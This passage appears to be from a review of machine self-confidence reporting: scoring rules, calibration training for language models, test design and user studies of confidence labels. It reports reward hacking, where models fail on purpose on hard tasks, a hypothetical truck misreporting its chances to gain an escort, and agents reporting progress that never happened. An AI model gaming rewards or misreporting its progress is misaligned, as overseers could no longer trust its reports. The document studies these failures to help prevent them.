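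Boeken and colleagues propose two remedies. One is to reward the forecaster for the decision-maker's results, with a suitably scaled proper score added. The other is to estimate only the gap between the forecast and the true chance, without the p(1 − p) term. A simple way to do this is to run the same task twice under the same forecast and multiply the two errors:

(q − o₁)(q − o₂)

If the runs are independent, the average of this product is (q − p)². A truck that reports its true chance of success then has an expected penalty of zero, whether that chance is 70 per cent or nothing, so it can't lower its expected penalty by failing. The method requires running every task twice, and the score is noisy and can be negative.

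### Training for calibration

Developers of language models face this problem directly, because they train one model both to answer and to state its confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error in the stated confidence. If a model has probability p of being right and reports p honestly, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model can't increase its expected reward by deliberately answering wrong.

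The balance between the two parts matters. The table compares the expected reward for honest effort, on a hard task and an easier one, with the expected reward for failing on purpose. Log loss, another proper scoring rule, is −ln of the probability given to what happened.

| Reward | Honest, 30% chance | Honest, 70% chance | Fails on purpose and predicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus Brier penalty only | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0 |
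| Success minus Brier penalty | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Success minus twice the Brier penalty | −0.12 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Success minus log loss | −0.31 | 0.09 | 0 |

With the last two rewards, a model does best by trying on the easier task and giving up on the hard one. Log loss has this effect whenever the chance of success is below about 65 per cent. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking and work out which rewards prevent it. The Brier penalty does so only if it is weighted no more heavily than a correct answer. In their experiments on practical datasets, models trained with rewards that don't prevent it sometimes gave up selectively, while models trained with the safe rewards were resistant. This failure would be easy to miss, because the model still tries on most tasks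 and its confidence looks accurate.

Tan and colleagues also design safe rewards that penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others that do the reverse. The first kind would suit the bakery, where a lost load costs more than a cancelled run.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Training for correct answers alone gave 63.0 per cent accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37, the same error it would get by always claiming certainty. The combined reward gave 62.1 per cent accuracy and a calibration error of 0.03. That is excellent calibration, but the Brier score of 0.21 was only a little better than the 0.24 that a constant forecast of 62.1 per cent would have got. The model had learned its average success rate much better than which answers were wrong. On six other sets of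 questions, its calibration error rose to 0.21.

Another solution is to fix the answers before training the confidence. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) first generate an answer to each question, then train the model only to judge it, so the model can't improve its reward by answering badly. For the training target, they measure how much several sampled answers vary and convert this to a probability with Platt scaling, instead of marking each answer right or wrong. In tests on a single small model, the calibration error was 7.2 per cent on familiar kinds of question and 3.2 per cent on mathematical word problems that the training had not included. A version trained with the Brier penalty had errors of 15.7 and 33.3 per cent.

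Work on the combined reward continues. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on it by also using the confidence that a model expresses during its reasoning.

These methods remove the incentive to fail but still leave the truck with a reason to influence the dispatcher. In the escort example, a truck trained with success minus the Brier penalty would do best by reporting just under 50 per cent. It would get its escort, succeed 90 per cent of the time and expect a reward of 0.64. If it accurately reported 90 per cent, it would lose the escort. The guarantee covers a model that answers a question and affects nothing else, so it doesn't apply to a truck whose reports bring help.

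### How many runs a test needs

Small samples make good forecasts look badly calibrated. If an evaluator spreads 100 runs evenly over ten bins, a perfectly calibrated system will show an expected calibration error of about 10 percentage points by chance. With 10,000 runs, this falls to about 1 point. Comparing two systems on the same runs takes far fewer than 10,000. In the earlier example of easy and hard deliveries, about 50 runs would usually be enough to show that the informed forecasts beat a constant forecast of 0.6.

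Physical tests are often much smaller than this. *Autonomous Robotic Navigation for Endovascular Brain-Computer Interface Access* (2026) tests a robot that steers through blood vessels and continually predicts its own risk of failure. The researchers ran 250 simulated attempts but only five physical ones for each combination of task and anatomy. If the physical robot fails one time in ten, there is a 59 per cent chance that five attempts will include no failures, leaving none to test its warnings against. The study does measure how many steps before a failure the first warning comes, which a single Brier score per run would miss.

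Forecasts of rare failures are even harder to test. If a truck crashes once in 5,000 runs, a system that always forecasts certain success has an expected Brier score of 0.0002, and one that forecasts the exact risk does better by only 0.00000004. Log loss is more useful in a test because a single crash after a forecast of certain success makes it infinite, though this severity also makes it unsafe as a training reward. No scoring rule can make up for having too few crashes in the test data.

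How precisely discrimination can be measured depends more on the number of failures than on the number of runs. If ten of 200 deliveries end in capture, a measured discrimination of 0.81 could easily be off by 0.1 in either direction.

### When conditions change

Testing a score on the same kind of tasks that produced it can't show how well it will work elsewhere. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) reports a more demanding test, in which researchers trained a driving planner on data from Singapore and compared its competence score with its errors in Boston. The score is calculated from how well the training data cover a new situation. The correlation was −0.09 on an error measure that takes the planner's confidence into account. Higher scores went with smaller errors, but the score accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in them, so a dispatcher could make almost no use of it.

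A change in conditions sometimes makes calibration much worse but leaves discrimination intact. On the unfamiliar word problems, the two models trained by Jenane and colleagues separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, at about 0.67, but their calibration errors differed by a factor of ten. A depot that moves to a new town could therefore keep using the old scores to rank deliveries, check the ranking as results come in, and refit the curve that turns scores into success rates. Refitting after the ambush can also correct the average predicted success rate, lowering it from 95 per cent to 70. But it can't show which runs down the long road will meet the gang, because the planner scores them all 0.79.

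## What users do with the scores

Even with a perfectly calibrated forecast, a dispatcher deciding whether to send the truck also needs to consider what a delivery, a capture and a cancelled run are worth.

### The chance of success that justifies a run

In the main study of how people use FaMSeC scores, participants played the dispatcher in a simulated version of the truck problem. They gained 1 point for a successful delivery, lost 1 for a capture and lost 0.25 for refusing to send the truck. If the truck's chance of success is p, sending it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. Sending it is therefore better than refusing when 2p − 1 is above −0.25, or when p is above 37.5 per cent.

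The expression 2p − 1 is also the probability-only version of outcome assessment, so in this game the score equals the average number of points from a dispatch. Sending the truck is the better choice at any score above −0.25, which is well below the score's neutral point of zero. Sending a truck with a 45 per cent chance of success loses 0.1 points on average and refusing loses 0.25, so sending is better even though the truck's score of −0.1 looks like a warning.

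The threshold moves with the stakes. If a delivery is worth G, a capture costs L and a refusal costs C, sending pays when

p > (L − C) / (G + L)

If the penalty for capture were 10 points instead of 1, the truck would need an 89 per cent chance of success to justify leaving the depot. A truck with a 70 per cent chance should go when the penalty is 1 point and stay when it is 10, though its score is 0.4 in both cases.

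The dispatcher can't read this threshold directly from the margin version of outcome assessment, because that score also depends on the truck's own rewards. With the rewards at the fork and a minimum of zero, the threshold of a 37.5 per cent chance of success gives a margin score of −0.39 on the short road and −0.57 on the long one. A score of −0.5 therefore means a 31 per cent chance of delivery on the short road, so the dispatcher should refuse, but a 42 per cent chance on the long road, so the dispatcher should send the truck.

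An engineer can fix this by measuring results in the dispatcher's points instead of the truck's and setting the minimum to the value of a refusal, here −0.25. The margin score is then positive exactly when sending the truck is better on average. This works for any stakes, as long as someone can state them and the dispatcher cares only about the average.

### The truck study

McGinley and Ahmed describe the study's design. The researchers recruited and paid 255 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person saw 30 delivery problems on randomly generated maps and chose "go" or "no go" for each. The truck planned with Monte Carlo tree search. Each participant stayed in one reporting condition throughout: outcome assessment, solver quality, both or neither. The scores appeared as ratings on a verbal scale. Quizzes beforehand checked that people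 understood the task, and a questionnaire afterwards measured their trust in the truck.

The researchers expected reporting the scores to raise participants' points and trust and speed up their decisions. According to McGinley and Ahmed, reporting either or both scores had a strong positive effect on points, a weaker positive effect on trust and a negligible effect on decision time. Israelsen and colleagues instead emphasize that the group that received both scores did significantly better than the other groups and reported slightly higher trust. Both accounts could be true if each score helped and the two together helped most, but neither gives group averages or effect sizes. The results come from Israelsen's 2019 doctoral thesis, *Algorithmic Assurances and Self-Assessment of Competency Boundaries in Autonomous Systems*, and a conference paper, *Machine Self-confidence in Autonomous Systems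 via Meta-analysis of Decision Processes* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2019).

It is not obvious why solver quality helped, since participants could only send the truck or refuse, and a poor solver is no reason to refuse if the predicted results are good enough. The surrogate's errors may have made solver quality partly a measure of how hard each map was, which would have given participants two noisy readings of difficulty instead of one. If so, a better surrogate might make the solver quality score less useful to them.

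Israelsen and colleagues interpret the small rise in trust as a sign of reasonable calibration, since the deliveries were difficult and didn't warrant a large rise. The result is consistent with that interpretation but doesn't establish it, because well-calibrated trust is higher for deliveries the truck can make and lower for those it can't. A questionnaire after 30 deliveries measures only overall trust, which would be the same if people had trusted the truck slightly more on every map, including the hopeless ones.

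### Random reports and a choice of driver

A later experiment tested whether people notice when the reports are worthless. Two 2022 papers describe it, *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* and *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022). Conlon's project page, *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making*, lists both under a single study of 155 people, so they are not independent confirmations.

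Participants guided a simulated robot across a 31-by-8 grid to a goal. Driving into a crater ended the task, and patches of debris could push the robot off course when it drove itself. The map showed only the robot's surroundings and the areas it had already explored. At any moment the participant could let the robot drive, take manual control or abort.

Each task started with a bonus of 5 points. A crash lost all 5, aborting lost 3, and each manual move lost 0.1. A user deciding at the start whether to abort or let the robot drive should therefore have let it drive if its chance of success was above 40 per cent. Thirty manual moves lost as many points as aborting, so taking over was worthwhile only for short stretches.

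Before some tasks, participants read a sentence saying that the robot had, for example, "good confidence in navigating to the goal". For some participants the rating came from the robot's outcome assessment, based on 100 simulated runs, while for the others the software picked one of five ratings at random. In half of the conditions, the robot also chose its moves at random half the time. Everyone did one group of tasks without seeing any ratings.

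Teams failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none. The paper calls the effect moderate, with a Cramér's V of 0.22 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). But the reported chi-squared of 19.8 on 904 tasks implies a V of 0.15, which most researchers would call small. The test also treats every task as independent, although each person did about eight.

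Fewer failures don't necessarily mean better decisions. Participants aborted more often when the robot gave a report, and a participant who aborted every task would never crash. The analysis compares successes, failures and aborts, but not the bonus points people earned, which would have shown whether they aborted the right tasks.

The effect on trust was weaker still. Informed reports slightly raised ratings of the robot's capability and reliability, but neither rise was statistically significant (p = 0.06 and 0.25). The abstract of *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’* nevertheless lists "increased trust" among the results. How well the robot drove had a much larger effect, with the competent robot rated at least one standard deviation above the one that moved at random half the time.

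The most important finding concerns who drove. The researchers measured this with the control proportion:

control proportion = (robot's moves − participant's moves) / (all moves)

The measure of control runs from −1, when the participant makes every move, to 1, when the robot does. Participants did more of the driving themselves after "bad" and "very bad" reports than after "fair" or better ones, and they tended to follow both accurate and inaccurate reports. They had little chance to learn that the reports might be random, because nobody told them and they had only four tasks with reports.

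The study shows that people act on reports, and that there were fewer failures when people received informed reports than when they received none. Because the paper includes random reports in its charts but not in its tests of failures and trust, it leaves open how much of that reduction came from the information in the reports and how much from the extra caution that any report might produce.

### A physical robot

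Conlon and colleagues ran a third experiment, with real hardware. It was a demonstration in which the paper's first author played the supervisor, although Israelsen and colleagues cite it as a human participant study with similar findings. A wheeled robot crossed a room ten times, with a cardboard box put in its way on each run. The box caused a mismatch with the robot's predictions, which triggered a new assessment, and the robot reported "very bad confidence" in reaching the goal within 100 seconds. The supervisor steered it around the box with a PlayStation controller and handed back control. The robot then reported "very good confidence" and finished the route.

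This shows that the reports can arrive in time for a supervisor to act on them. But the supervisor had helped design the system and knew what the labels meant, so an ordinary user might respond differently. Conlon and colleagues write that full studies with human participants are still needed. Conlon's page *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* announces one in which 21 people had to divide their attention between a live ground robot and other tasks, but it gives no results.

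Recent studies have shifted to agents that run on language models, and they usually don't test users. Yang and colleagues cite the 2022 experiment as evidence that self-assessments help operators decide when to take over. They conclude from their own 2026 tests that current models can't support reliable trust calibration, because the models so often report progress that hasn't happened. No human supervised the agents in those tests. If real supervisors follow reports as readily as the online participants did, they would have no reason to step in when an agent drops a mop and confidently reports no change.

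### Words, numbers and scales

Both online studies showed people word labels instead of numbers. The labels are easy to read, but each covers a wide range of scores, and the ranges differ between papers. The table converts the labels to chances of success, assuming the probability-only version of each score.

| Label | 2022 experiment | 2024 demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Very bad | Below 12.5% | Below 25% |
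| Bad | 12.5–37.5% | 25–40% |
| Fair | 37.5–62.5% | 40–60% |
| Good | 62.5–87.5% | 60–75% |
| Very good | Above 87.5% | 75% and above |

A robot with an 80 per cent chance of success would have "good" confidence on the first scale and "very good" on the second. The 2022 boundary between "bad" and "fair" happens to match the 37.5 per cent threshold of the truck game, so a dispatcher in that game could refuse every truck rated "bad" or worse. If the penalty for a capture were 3 points, the threshold would be 69 per cent, in the middle of "good", and the dispatcher could no longer decide which trucks to send from the label alone.

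The 2022 experiment used the margin version, which makes its explanations of the labels misleading. Participants read that "fair" meant an equal chance of exceeding or falling short of expectations. The robot gained 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for falling into a crater and lost 1 for each move. If a successful run takes 30 moves and a crash comes after 15, gains and losses balance at a success rate of 62 per cent, so a robot in the exact middle of "fair" would succeed more often than the explanation implied.

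As printed, the formula in each paper cannot produce a score below the middle of its scale, yet both systems issued "bad" or "very bad" reports. Both formulas feed the ratio UPM/LPM into an S-shaped curve, and both papers state that the ratio runs from minus to plus infinity, but only its logarithm has that range. The researchers presumably used the logarithm, and anyone building a display from these papers would need to do the same to produce the lower labels.

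Numbers avoid the problem of label boundaries, but the same number can mean different things on different scales. On FaMSeC's main scales, 0.5 is a clearly positive outcome assessment but a poor solver quality score, and on the 2024 scale for outcomes it is neutral. A dispatcher who sees two scores of 0.5 side by side could easily think they are equally good. A chance of success, such as "about 7 deliveries in 10", needs no explanation of the scale, and the display could show the threshold beside it, such as "send if above 4 in 10". Neither online study compared words with numbers, so how much this would help is unknown.

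How many scores to show depends on what the user can do in response. In an example from Israelsen and Ahmed, a high solver quality score assures an operator that the solver can be trusted in the current situation. That assurance covers only the solver, but a busy operator may extend it to the whole task. An engineer who can allow more planning time needs the solver quality score, while a dispatcher who can only send the system or refuse needs the chance of success and a warning when there is reason to doubt the model behind it.

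The prototype rover display by McGinley and Ahmed, described earlier, shows the full distribution of predicted results. They expected this to improve decisions and protect trust after a failure. An operator who had seen that a rover's low confidence came from obstacles it could hardly avoid might still trust it after it got stuck. They planned to record which parts of the display people used, but the proposal has no results. In the truck game, a full distribution would add no information beyond the chance of success, because every capture carries the same penalty. It becomes useful when failures differ in severity or users differ in the minimum result they will accept.

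### Better decisions and higher trust

Suppose half of the 30 deliveries in the truck game have an 80 per cent chance of success and the other half have 20 per cent. The table shows the average total for several ways of deciding. A dispatcher who follows the labels sends the truck when the rating is "fair" or better.

| Rule | Good prospects sent (of 15) | Poor prospects sent (of 15) | Average points |
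|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every run | 0 | 0 | −7.5 |
| Follow random labels | 9 | 9 | −3.0 |
| Send every truck | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Follow accurate labels | 15 | 0 | 5.25 |

Following random labels is worse than ignoring them and sending every truck. A questionnaire might not reveal this, since people who follow the labels could report the same trust in the truck in both groups. The control proportion wouldn't reveal it either, because it measures whether behaviour follows the reports, and following them is good only when they are right.

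A confidence report can also do harm by raising trust. If a truck succeeds 30 per cent of the time and its display always shows "very good", a dispatcher who believes the display will send it on all 30 runs and lose 12 points on average. A dispatcher who distrusts the truck and refuses every run loses only 7.5 points.

Johnson, Alarcon and colleagues summarise earlier work on machine-learning models in which performance mattered most for trust, but when performance dropped, accurate confidence led to higher trust. A system may therefore lose less trust by flagging a likely mistake than by making the same mistake with high confidence. This is a good reason to report low scores honestly, but trust still doesn't measure whether people decided well.

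*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (2022) suggests measuring the steps separately. Its framework distinguishes the robot's self-assessment, its communication of that assessment, the human's understanding of it, and the robot's perception of what the human intends. For the truck, the depot could check the forecasts against outcomes, ask dispatchers what chance of success they think "good" means, and count how often they sent trucks that scored above the threshold and refused those that scored below it. A low point total could come from a failure at any of these steps, and each failure needs a different fix.

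### From paid participants to trained operators

Online participants are in some ways suitable test subjects, because FaMSeC is meant for people who are not roboticists. A new dispatcher with a map, a verbal rating and no knowledge of the software is in much the same position as a participant in the truck study. Israelsen and colleagues also had good reasons to limit participants' choice to "go" or "no go". McGinley and Ahmed explain that this made the task easier for non-experts to understand and reduced other influences on trust.

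The stakes are harder to reproduce. *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans* (2019) warns that it is difficult to convince Mechanical Turk workers that anything is at stake, and reports that bonuses made no meaningful difference to performance. It also cites evidence that about a quarter of workers do several tasks at once or take breaks partway through. Inattentive participants might follow a label to avoid studying the map, in which case trained operators would follow it less. But operators supervising several vehicles under time pressure might follow it just as readily.

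Experience could also change the result in either direction. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) summarises earlier findings that people are less likely to ask for advice when they are confident in their own abilities, and more likely to ask when the adviser expresses confidence. A veteran dispatcher may therefore ignore a warning that a beginner would follow. But a veteran who has seen hundreds of outcomes could also learn that "good" means seven deliveries in ten, or that the ratings are worthless on wet days. Participants who saw four or 30 reports had little opportunity to learn such patterns.

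The games also excluded the worst source of error in the reports, a wrong model of the world. The truck and the competent grid robot planned with the same rules that the game followed, so no unmodelled ambush could make a high score false. The studies therefore give some idea of how people respond when a system's model is right. A trained operator's main advantage may be noticing when the model is wrong, for example because another driver has mentioned motorcycles parked along the long road. Neither game gave participants such information, so neither could show whether a high score would have led them to ignore it.

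A depot could measure how much the score helps its own dispatchers by showing it on a random half of runs and comparing the points earned with and without it. With the mix of deliveries in the last table, the depot would need about 380 runs with the score and 380 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain from accurate labels over sending every truck. At one delivery per truck per day, that would take one truck about two years, or ten trucks about eleven weeks. If the dispatchers already refuse some of the worst runs, the gain would be smaller and the experiment would have to be longer.
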